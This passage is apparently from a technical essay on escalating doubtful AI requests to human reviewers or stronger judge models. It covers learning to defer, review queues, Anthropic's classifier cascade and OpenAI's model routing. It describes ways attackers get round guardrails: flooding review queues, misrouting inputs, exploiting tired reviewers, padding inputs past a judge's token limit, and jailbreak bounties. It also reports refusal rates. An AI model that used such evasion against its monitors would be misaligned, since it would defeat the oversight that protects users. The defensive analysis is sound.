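For agents, the best protection is to let the work continue but hold any action with serious consequences, such as a payment or a deletion, until a check has run. OpenAI's library looks for planted instructions before and after each use of an outside tool, so the check could run at those points. If the guardrail recovers in a few minutes, the user loses little. Held actions should expire if the check doesn't run within a time limit. If they went ahead instead, an attacker who can keep the guardrail down would only have to wait.

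An operator can't do the same with a chatbot's answer without making the user wait for it, because the harm can begin as soon as someone reads it. A later check can lead to a closed account, a warning to a person whose private details have leaked, or a better filter, but it can't take back instructions the user has already copied or help someone in distress who acted on bad advice hours earlier. If the poisoner asked the Swahili question on Monday evening and a reviewer translates it on Tuesday, the poisoner already has the answer. The reviewer may not even realize anything is wrong, because the farmer could have asked in the same words.

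## Asking a human reviewer

The guardrail has only its score of 0.04, which is uninformative. A reviewer who speaks Swahili could read the question about the pesticide tin along with the rest of the conversation, where the farmer may have mentioned a shed or a leak. If the purpose were still unclear, the reviewer could ask the farmer.

People are also better placed to settle questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a joke about a religion is satire or abuse. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) treats escalation as a transfer of authority, because in some contested cases there may be no objective truth for the reviewer to find. A person can also explain the decision, reconsider it on appeal and answer for it if it was careless. Holding reviewers accountable is fair only if they can read the language, have enough time and are free to say no.

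### Learning when to hand over

The simplest escalation rule sends a case to a person whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a fixed level, but it ignores how accurate the person is. Madras and colleagues proposed a better approach in 2018, called learning to defer. The system trains on past cases that include the expert's own decisions, and learns both to classify and to recognize which cases to hand over. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the first training method for this approach that provably leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

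For one case, let *y* be the correct label, *h* the classifier's answer and *m* the expert's answer. Let *r* be 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is

*L* = (1 − *r*) · 1{*h* ≠ *y*} + *r* · 1{*m* ≠ *y*}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In words, the system pays 1 whenever whoever decides the case gets it wrong, and training tries to make the average payment as small as possible. The general version replaces these payments with any costs the operator chooses, including a charge for the expert's time.

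Under the best possible rule, the classifier hands a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right. A guardrail that is 80% sure should hand the case to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time on such cases, but decide for itself if the reviewer is right only 70% of the time. If every handover carries the same penalty *c*, this becomes the older rule of deciding only when confidence is at least 1 − *c*.

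Software can't easily minimize *L* directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over" as one more label the network can choose and train on a smoother loss:

−log *p*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *p*(hand over)

Here *p* is the probability the network gives to each choice. The left-hand term rewards the network for favouring the correct label. The other term rewards it for handing an example to the expert, but only if the expert got that example right. Training the network to classify and hand over at the same time lets a simple classifier concentrate on cases where the expert is weak, instead of doing a mediocre job on everything.

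That specialization has a drawback. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that the classifier will be worst at the cases it usually hands over, and it will have to decide them itself when no reviewer is available. They therefore train the two parts separately.

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities, which aren't available for an off-distribution input. A harm score of 0.04 amounts to 96% confidence that the Swahili question is harmless. Because this is higher than the accuracy of a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the rule leaves the question with the guardrail, even if the guardrail's real accuracy in Swahili is 70%. The reviewer's accuracy is also estimated from past cases, few of which will have been about chemistry in Swahili. The off-distribution detector would therefore have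 to override the rule.

### Which cases reach a person

Even on familiar inputs, using a classifier's raw confidence to choose cases for human review is wasteful. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. A language model acting as moderator answered each case in one of four ways: no violation, violation, too little evidence, or a policy that doesn't settle the case. A much simpler model then estimated how likely that answer was to be right, based on the probabilities behind the answer, the moderator's stated confidence, and whether the moderator had chosen one of the two inconclusive options. Cases with a low estimate went to a person.

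When GPT-4o-mini moderated the texts, this method escalated 148 of about 900 test cases, while the best simple confidence rule escalated 331. Judging from the published scores, the 148 cases included about 105 of the moderator's 150 errors, and the 331 included about 117. Reviewers would have caught nearly as many errors while checking less than half as many cases.

The paper also reports that costs fell from $132 to $38, but that drop seems too large. Leaving all 150 errors uncaught cost $127, or about 85 cents each. A review cost about 64% as much, or 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone cost $80. The paper's formula gives a lower total because it subtracts the cost of every caught error from a sum that already excludes those errors. Counting everything once gives about $118 for the new method, $207 for the simple rule and $127 for never asking a person. Badly chosen escalations can therefore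 cost more than they save, though review would save much more where a missed harm costs far more than 85 cents.

On videos, the method did no better than the best simple rule for three of the nine moderator models. The inconclusive answers may still help an operator decide who should review a case. A request with too little evidence needs a reviewer who can supply what is missing, such as a Swahili speaker, while a gap in the policy needs someone with the authority to change it.

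Escalating only low-confidence cases can also keep the most contested ones from human reviewers. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. The model's confidence was slightly worse than chance at identifying the comments raters disagreed on (AUROC 0.46), and its uncertainty had almost no correlation with their disagreement (−0.04). The model gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, though only 30% of raters thought it was. Under such an escalation rule, the filter would have removed that comment without human review.

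Yadav got a much better signal, with an AUROC of 0.75, by asking the model about six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and measuring how uncertain its answers were across them. But the same method scored only 0.52 on hate speech from another platform. Some specialist classifiers didn't have the problem in the first place.

Finding contested cases is also a different aim from avoiding serious mistakes. Yadav set a penalty of 5 for a missed toxic comment, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it carries an average penalty of 0.5, the same as a review, so asking a person doesn't reduce the penalty. With these penalties, choosing cases by the model's ordinary confidence worked better than choosing them by the six questions. An operator who wants people to settle questions of value will have to request some reviews that don't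 lower the average penalty.

### Reviewers are not equally good all day

The formula for learning to defer treats the expert's accuracy as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues replace the expert's average accuracy with the probability that the expert is right at time *t*. They estimate this probability with a network that carries information from one case to the next, including whether the expert was right on earlier cases. When the expert is doing badly, the classifier handles more cases itself.

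In their image test, this raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points for three simulated reviewers, whose performance rose and fell in the same pattern as that of real annotators. The gains on hate speech were 0.9 to 1.35 points. On chest X-rays, AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836, though Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's drift to make the methods easier to tell apart. They also replayed 200 real answers from each image annotator and found similar gains, but one of the three was too small to distinguish from chance.

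Most of the improvement in the image test came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers made the result at most 0.36 points worse. An operator might get much of the benefit just by knowing when in a shift its reviewers tend to do badly. A system that relies on feedback also learns about a reviewer only from the cases it hands over. If it stops handing them over after a bad hour, it won't detect that the reviewer has recovered.

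Reviewers can become less accurate when most of the cases selected for them have the same answer. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people each sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When 90% of the images were smooth, people classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% when the two kinds were balanced. Accuracy didn't fall over the session, so tiredness doesn't explain the difference. Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer.

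A queue of unfamiliar requests would probably be even more lopsided, because most of them are harmless. If guardrail reviewers behaved like the galaxy volunteers, they would wrongly refuse some of those harmless requests. But research on airport screening and breast X-rays, which Pesenti and colleagues also discuss, found the opposite mistake, in which people who rarely see a dangerous item tend to miss it when it appears. This is more worrying for a safety filter, since reviewers who have approved 500 harmless requests in a row may approve the next one out of habit. The galaxy volunteers were not experts, so it is hard to say which mistake would be more common. Operators can tell reviewers roughly what share of the queue is harmful, and can mix in test cases with known answers to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

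### When the queue fills

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and escalates 1% of them. At two minutes each, those 10,000 cases take about 333 hours of review a day. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work in a shift, the service needs 56 reviewers every day.

That calculation is for a steady flow of about 417 cases an hour. Suppose the service keeps 17 reviewers on duty around the clock, enough for about 500 cases an hour. Then a radio programme in Tanzania recommends the chatbot, and 3,000 extra questions in Swahili arrive within an hour. By the end of that hour, about 2,900 cases are waiting. A new case will then wait nearly six hours, and the backlog will take about 35 hours to clear.

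Even this assumes that every reviewer can read Swahili. If only two can, they will get through 60 questions an hour and need 50 hours to finish. Alves and colleagues designed a system for teams with differing skills that assigns a whole set of cases at once, based on each reviewer's strengths and daily limit. It can't make up for a shortage of Swahili readers, but it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average in tests with simulated teams of nine fraud analysts.

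A system can also become choosier as the queue grows. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best policy for a model that shares its work with a limited pool of experts. It hands a case over only if

*c* · (1 − *a*) > *M*(*b*)

where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer, *a* is the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence, and *M*(*b*) is the cost of adding one more case to a queue of *b*. *M* includes the price of the review and the extra waiting the case will cause. Waiting costs can rise quickly. In a version of the model where experts finish at most one case per step, the cost of clearing the queue is proportional to *b*(*b* + 1), so a queue twice as long costs nearly four times as much.

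When the queue is full, the policy sends out the model's own answer. A guardrail that did this would rely on the verdict it had reason to doubt, and the Swahili question would pass. Saketos and colleagues also assume that experts are always right and that cases arrive independently. The second assumption fails when a single event makes thousands of requests unfamiliar at once.

Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed responses and added to congestion. Waymo had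 introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution early in its deployment. The rule had worked in smaller power cuts, but Waymo hadn't adapted it to the size of its fleet.

In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some lights were out by noon, but requests rose well above normal only at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary traffic, rather than the queue, caused some of those stops. At a hearing covered by Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

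A car waiting for an answer stood still at the junction. That would have been safe for one car on a quiet street, but when many cars were waiting, some blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, suggested that staff might have needed to free particular cars before the rest could move. Handling each request separately could therefore be a mistake even with enough staff.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. A guardrail's operator could likewise treat a surge of Swahili questions as one problem. Du and colleagues used 500 labelled examples to reset their confidence threshold for each language. At two minutes per example, reviewers could label that many in about 17 hours. The operator could then let the guardrail decide some of the Swahili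 questions without review. Stopping referrals to reviewers before anyone has checked the guardrail's accuracy would also clear the queue, but only by failing open.

### Overloading and misdirecting reviewers

An attacker can deliberately fill the review queue. Generating 5,000 strange but harmless requests costs very little, and reviewing them at two minutes each takes 167 hours. If the system lets requests through when the queue is full, the attacker can send a harmful one. If it blocks them instead, the attacker has shut out everyone else whose request needs a review.

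Limiting how many reviews each account can trigger makes it harder for an attacker to flood the reviewers with requests, although the attacker can open more accounts. The operator can also reserve some reviewers for long-standing customers and group near-identical requests so that one person reviews them together. That reviewer should check that the requests match before approving them, because an attacker could hide a harmful request among similar harmless ones.

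An attacker may instead try to send a case to the wrong judge. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, tested this on a system that sent each image either to a classifier or to one of three simulated experts. They made small changes to the images to fool the router, which chooses who decides. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%, and to 13.4% when they steered images to the weakest expert. They also suggest that an attacker could do this for money, by sending extra work to a partner whom the system pays per case.

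Their defence, SARD, trains the router against the worst small change to each input. Accuracy under the same two attacks was 49.8% and 64.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 67.0%. SARD has a mathematical guarantee that holds under certain conditions. If the classifier's error is within ε₀ of the best achievable and the router's training loss is within ε₁ of its best, the system's worst-case loss is within ε₀ + *k*ε₁ of the best achievable, where *k* is a constant.

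The guarantee covers only changes below a set size, and even the best achievable result may be poor. It doesn't cover a flood of new requests, because an attacker who sends those doesn't need to alter an existing one. It also suits text poorly, since someone can rewrite a whole request, or mix languages so that it reaches a reviewer who understands only half of it. A simple precaution is to let reviewers skip cases they can't judge, without counting this against their speed.

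The attacker can also take advantage of tired reviewers. After hundreds of harmless requests, a reviewer may quickly approve a harmful one that comes with a plausible story about a farm. Requiring two approvals for the most dangerous topics would help. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of harmful requests, only 4% will get past both. But two people at the end of the same long shift are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer should be fresh and shouldn't see the first decision. A second review doubles the work, so it is practical for only a small part of the queue.

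### While the request waits

The system should hold the answer until the reviewer decides, and tell the user that a person will read the request and roughly how long the review will take. The user can then withdraw a private message or look for help elsewhere. The rest of the conversation can usually continue. Reviewers should start with the cases where delay would do the most harm, although users will learn to describe their requests as urgent.

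Every waiting request needs a time limit, as an agent's held action does, and the operator needs to decide in advance what happens when the time runs out. A possible insult could then go through, but a question about poisonous gas should not. The operator needs a similar rule for new cases that arrive when the queue is full.

A refusal after six hours would be worse for the farmer than an immediate one, which would let them seek help elsewhere sooner. While the question waits, the system could tell them in Swahili to keep away from the tin and explain how to reach a poison helpline. The system could give anyone that advice, so a reviewer wouldn't need to approve it.

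## Asking a stronger model to judge

A human reviewer might take six hours to reach the Swahili question about the pesticide tin. A stronger model could judge it in seconds, at any hour, and do the same for thousands of similar questions. It was probably also trained on far more Swahili than the few hundred sentences in the guardrail's training data.

In a cascade, a stronger judge lets the weaker one be much more cautious. Suppose the weaker judge flags 5% of a million daily requests, nearly all of them harmless. Few operators would refuse 50,000 requests a day, but rechecking them takes only some extra computing, and most users would never notice. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares this second check to passing a case up to a manager.

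### How Anthropic built its cascade

The cascade with the most public testing is probably the one Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. It covers only requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

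The work began with the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found one jailbreak against it that worked on all eight questions, after 100 hours. They had found four against the older pair of separate guards, in an average of 27 hours each. Disguising a request also tends to make the main model's answers worse. Two such disguises cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between 32% and 49% suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

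The exchange classifier was expensive to run, so the next version first screened every exchange with a classifier that cost about a third as much. This cheaper classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the stronger one, and its threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's own collection. Costs fell by a factor of 5.4, including a factor of three from a newer, more efficient version of the stronger classifier. The cheaper classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it ran on every exchange.

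Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the lightweight classifier with an activation probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Since the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. By the paper's estimate, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

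The probe was harder to train than to run, because each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. If an answer turns harmful only after 200 words, ordinary training teaches the probe to give the harmless opening a high score too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight in training to the passages with the highest scores. The probe then did nearly as well as the small classifier against a stored set of attacks, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

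In the final system, the probe reads everything. When it finds an exchange suspicious, a classifier built from the model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it as well, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The table compares the four systems.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older guards | Serious breaches found | Share of real traffic refused |
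|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate guards | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

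Refusals probably fell by less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38%, a figure from its 2025 paper on the original system. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that system for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic. Measured against that rate, refusals fell by about a third, and the two-stage cascade refused even less.

The breach counts for the last three systems are too small to rank them, since one more breach would have doubled the final system's rate. Bounty hunters may also miss jailbreaks. None of them found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade, but a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across many questions. For the final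 system, the paper reports no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions after about 1,700 hours of testing.

Anthropic has since used a similar design for cybersecurity. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on the 2026 model Claude Opus 5, a probe checks every request and passes anything it flags to a second model. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else Opus 5 reads.

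### Which requests get a second look

Anthropic's cascade sends a request to the stronger judge only if the weaker judge flags it as suspicious, so it wouldn't escalate a Swahili question with a harm score of 0.04. A cascade of this kind can't catch harmful requests that its weaker judge misses. If the weaker judge flags 30 out of 100 harmful requests in Swahili, the other 70 get through even if the stronger judge is perfect.

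Escalating on uncertainty doesn't help much either. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a rule that escalates a request when

|*s* − *t*| < *δ*

where *s* is the score, *t* is the threshold and *δ* is a margin that the operator chooses. With a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05, requests scoring between 0.10 and 0.20 get a second look. Widening the margin to 0.15 brings in everything from 0 to 0.30, which includes the Swahili question but probably also most harmless traffic. The stronger judge then accounts for most of the running time.

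Escalating to a stronger model can take a lot of compute. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) paired a very small guard with one about 54 times its size. Increasing escalation from 43% to 62% of requests and from 35% to 58% of answers raised the pair's scores on a multilingual test by 3.7 and 5.2 points, but it meant that the large guard judged most of the traffic.

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sends a case to a larger guard model when it predicts that the case will be hard for a smaller one. Lee and colleagues ran the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 on the same labelled examples. They marked an example as hard if the small guard got it wrong and the large one got it right. In one such example, a user asked how to hide a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the small guard wrongly flagged the exchange as harmful. They then trained a router to predict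 which new cases would be hard, using the small guard's internal representation of the text.

On one test set, perfect routing would have sent only 5.09% of cases to the large guard and raised the F1 score to 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the small guard alone and 0.71 for the large one. (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.) The actual router reached 0.73 in less than half the large guard's time. On five of six test sets, it also identified hard cases better than a rule based on the small guard's uncertainty.

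Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much a bad router can hurt:

expected loss ≤ loss with perfect routing + *M*√*P*

Here *P* is the probability that the router picks the wrong guard, and *M* measures how much the two guards' losses typically differ. If the router is wrong 4% of the time, the extra loss is at most 0.2*M*.

Unlike a suspicion rule, such a router could escalate a question that the small guard labels safe with high confidence. But it learns from past mistakes, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may choose badly if its training examples aren't varied enough. If those examples include almost no Swahili, nobody knows *P* for the farmer's question.

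Escalating by topic seems more promising. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI systems in which a light filter checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous field such as biology, and if it does, runs a classifier that uses more compute. A calmly worded question about poisonous gas would reach the second classifier even if nothing about it seemed suspicious. The filter would still have to recognize chemistry in Swahili, but that is probably easier than recognizing bad intent, especially if the question names the pesticide.

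The most direct solution is to escalate to a stronger model whenever the off-distribution detector gives a warning. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that adding one such detector to a guard made it flag 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili. That would be terrible if every flag meant a refusal, but it is manageable if flagged conversations only go to the stronger model for review and Swahili is a small part of the traffic.

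### Is the stronger judge better at unfamiliar cases?

All this assumes that the stronger judge does better on cases the weaker one can't judge reliably. Some good evidence supports this. Feng and colleagues trained guards on a deliberately narrow set of examples and tested them on seven kinds of AI misbehaviour that the set left out, such as lying about failed tool calls. One guard caught 91% of familiar harms but only 39% of unfamiliar ones. Larger guards did better, but a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and an off-distribution detector matched or beat a guard about 20 times its size that had no detector. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, also found that larger guards within a family were consistently better at detecting harm.

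A larger model doesn't always judge better, though. Young found that the smaller model was more accurate in two guard families. In one of them, Llama Guard 3, the model with 1 billion parameters scored 59.9% and the one with 8 billion scored 48.4%. *UniGuard* reports only marginal gains from larger models on interfaces absent from training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concludes that unfamiliar inputs remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers, which are the two parts of Anthropic's final cascade.

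*SafeRoute* shows that a larger guard can be better overall and still be the wrong choice for finding harm that a smaller one missed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught a smaller share of harmful items than the small Llama Guard on four of six test sets, but its flags were more often correct. That makes it useful in a cascade that escalates on suspicion, where the stronger judge mainly has to clear false alarms. Granite Guardian, a different guard of the same size, caught more harm than the small Llama Guard on four of the six sets.

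The most relevant test for the farmer is language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards that judge each action an AI agent proposes. Only the user's instruction was translated, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the language. Error rates for frontier models, the most capable available, changed by about one point at most. Several guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked harmless actions more often, by up to 5 points. Some guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed attacks more often, by up to 7.4 points in Amharic.

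This is weaker support for escalating to a frontier model than it looks. Only one frontier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tested in Swahili, and it gave exactly the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the user's instruction. So its verdicts were stable in Swahili because it judged the agent's actions without relying on the instruction. The pesticide question involves no action, so a model would have to judge the words of the request.

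People also try to make a judge stronger by having it reason in writing before it decides. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared guards that do this with LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that gives its verdict immediately. All of them learned from the same 127,465 examples. Averaged over prompts, answers and refusals, LeanGuard's F1 score was 82.9 out of 100, while reasoning guards with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters scored 82.1 and 82.5. LeanGuard needed about a hundredth of the computing.

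To separate the effect of reasoning from that of size, Na also trained the same base model with and without written reasoning. Both versions scored about 81.4. When Na had a reasoning guard redo its written reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only about 5% of inputs. The verdict usually seemed to be set before the guard wrote its reasoning, which then served to justify it. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 45% of harmful ones, while the reasoning guard caught only 10%.

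These results come from standard tests, which, as Na points out, may be too easy for reasoning to help. Reasoning might help more with complicated rules or unfamiliar languages. The reasoning guards were also tiny compared with a frontier model. The study is a good reason to test reasoning before adopting it, but it doesn't show that a frontier model would misjudge the Swahili question. An operator should choose the stronger judge by testing it on harmful and harmless requests in Swahili, not by its size.

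### Mistakes that judges share

Even a judge that is better on average may fail on the same cases as the cheap one. Suppose the system escalates every unfamiliar request and keeps any block that the cheap judge would have made. A harmful request then gets through only if both judges miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that read the same input:

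P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the judges' miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each judge misses 20% of harmful requests, both miss 4% when their misses are uncorrelated and 12% when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the stronger judge would miss 60% of the harmful requests that the weaker judge missed, although it misses only 20% overall.

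Shared mistakes have a different effect in a cascade like Anthropic's, which refuses a request only if both stages flag it. A harmful request gets through if either stage clears it. Judges that raise the same false alarms therefore mostly cause extra refusals of harmless requests.

Judges may share mistakes because they were trained on similar text or on labels from the same older models. Some cases are also hard for everyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture.

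A stronger model can make many of the same mistakes as a weaker one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges that grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts. In the cases where a cheap decision model called Jev was most confidently wrong, larger language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A cascade that started with Jev saved money, but even with the best possible thresholds it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. Grading differs from safety screening, but the Swahili question might lead a cheap judge to make the same kind of confident error.

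Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure how many independent judges a group is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. Their ten small judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a set of safety examples it was 0.60, and a majority vote among the three was no more accurate than one of them on average.

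The same study's results are more favorable for a cascade that pairs a small judge with a frontier model, since the correlation between frontier and small models was only 0.07 on the general test. This conflicts somewhat with the result for Jev, and neither study tested unfamiliar inputs, so an operator would have to measure the overlap directly.

A judge that works differently from the filter may also help. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier agreed less about attacks than two classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. Training several copies of the same kind of guard doesn't have this advantage. Feng and colleagues combined five such guards, and the group caught slightly fewer unfamiliar harms than one guard alone because the five gave very similar scores.

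However, safeguards with different designs may still fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an old open model, including a guard model, probes and simple text filters, and couldn't show that any pair failed on usefully different requests. One of their probes separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but blocked none of the prompts that an automated search had adapted to it. Not every probe is hard to manipulate, then, although Anthropic's argument that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its answers may hold for the company's own larger probe.

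### Running up the cost and the delay

An attacker who can't fool the stronger judge may try to make it run more often. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, nearly all the compute goes to the 5.5% of exchanges that reach the classifier, so a request written to look suspicious can take about 18 times as much compute to check as an average one. This factor is larger in cascades that save more compute on ordinary traffic. It was only about three in the group's earlier two-stage cascade, because the first classifier already used a lot of compute.

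The extra cost may not matter much. If checking normally adds 1% to the cost of an answer, an 18-fold increase raises that to 18%, and a paying customer covers part of it. Capacity is the bigger problem. If an operator has enough computers to give 5.5% of traffic a second look, an attacker can double the load on them by increasing total traffic by 5.5% with requests that all need a second look. Honest users whose requests also need one then have to wait.

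The limits that protect human reviewers from a flood of requests also help here. Computing capacity is easier to add than reviewers, since an operator can often rent more computers within minutes. The operator can also charge for unusually expensive checks.

Attackers can also plant text that makes a judge's written reasoning much longer, as happened in the online shop. A judge that gives its verdict immediately avoids this. LeanGuard, for example, does a fixed amount of work on at most 512 tokens. But an attacker could put the harmful part of a long document after the 512th token, so the judge would have to read long inputs in pieces. Capping the length of the reasoning is simpler, although the operator still has to decide what happens when the judge reaches the cap without a verdict.

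If the stronger judge is overloaded, the system can rely on the weaker judge's verdict for a familiar request, but not for an unfamiliar one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) proposes a small guard, then a larger one, then human review for cases that remain uncertain. That works for a few hard cases, but sending people every request the stronger judge can't handle would only shift the backlog to them. The system would do better to apply the same rule as for a full review queue, which depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

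Adding stages also adds software that can fail. While testing their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks, no matter how good the classifiers were.

### When the stronger model answers

A system can also send a difficult request to a stronger model to answer, without first asking for a verdict. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced such a plan. If the system detected signs of acute distress, for example, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted manipulation better.

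Later that month OpenAI began testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to strong reactions from users by saying that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

This can work better than a verdict when neither "allow" nor "block" is a good response. A person in distress, for example, needs a careful reply. A stronger model might also handle the farmer's question well by explaining in Swahili how to keep away from the tin and dispose of it safely, without describing how to make the gas.

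Having the stronger model answer a request, rather than only judge it, changes what happens when the system is wrong. Someone who fools a judge gets whatever the main model would have written, but someone who fools a stronger answering model may get better instructions for making poisonous gas than the main model could write. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge might therefore prefer to send such requests to a weaker model. When a user is in distress, the main danger is a careless reply, so a more capable model is the better choice.

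Routing to a stronger answering model has the same gap as a cascade that escalates on suspicion. OpenAI's system had to recognize a conversation as sensitive before it could switch models. If it missed distress in a Swahili message, the user would get the ordinary model's reply.

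## Giving a reduced answer

A system that gives a reduced answer to the Swahili question about the pesticide tin provides less detail than it could. It might tell the farmer to keep the tin away from all cleaning products, move it outdoors and call a poison helpline. It would not explain which products react with the pesticide or what the reaction gives off, so the reply would be of little use to the poisoner.

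The case for giving a reduced answer is that most doubtful requests are legitimate, and most of the people making them need much less than the best model can do. A harmful answer is usually most dangerous where it goes beyond what the person could have found elsewhere. Withholding only the most advanced help therefore affects ordinary users little but denies attackers much of what they wanted. The system also doesn't have to work out who is asking, which helps because a farmer and a poisoner may use the same words.

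Tests of Claude Fable 5 suggest that a weaker model's answer can be much better than a refusal. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, many of which set off Anthropic's classifiers. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a news article, the system scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38% of the whole test. Someone doing original research might lose much more from switching to a weaker model than these exam results suggest.

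### What a system can hold back

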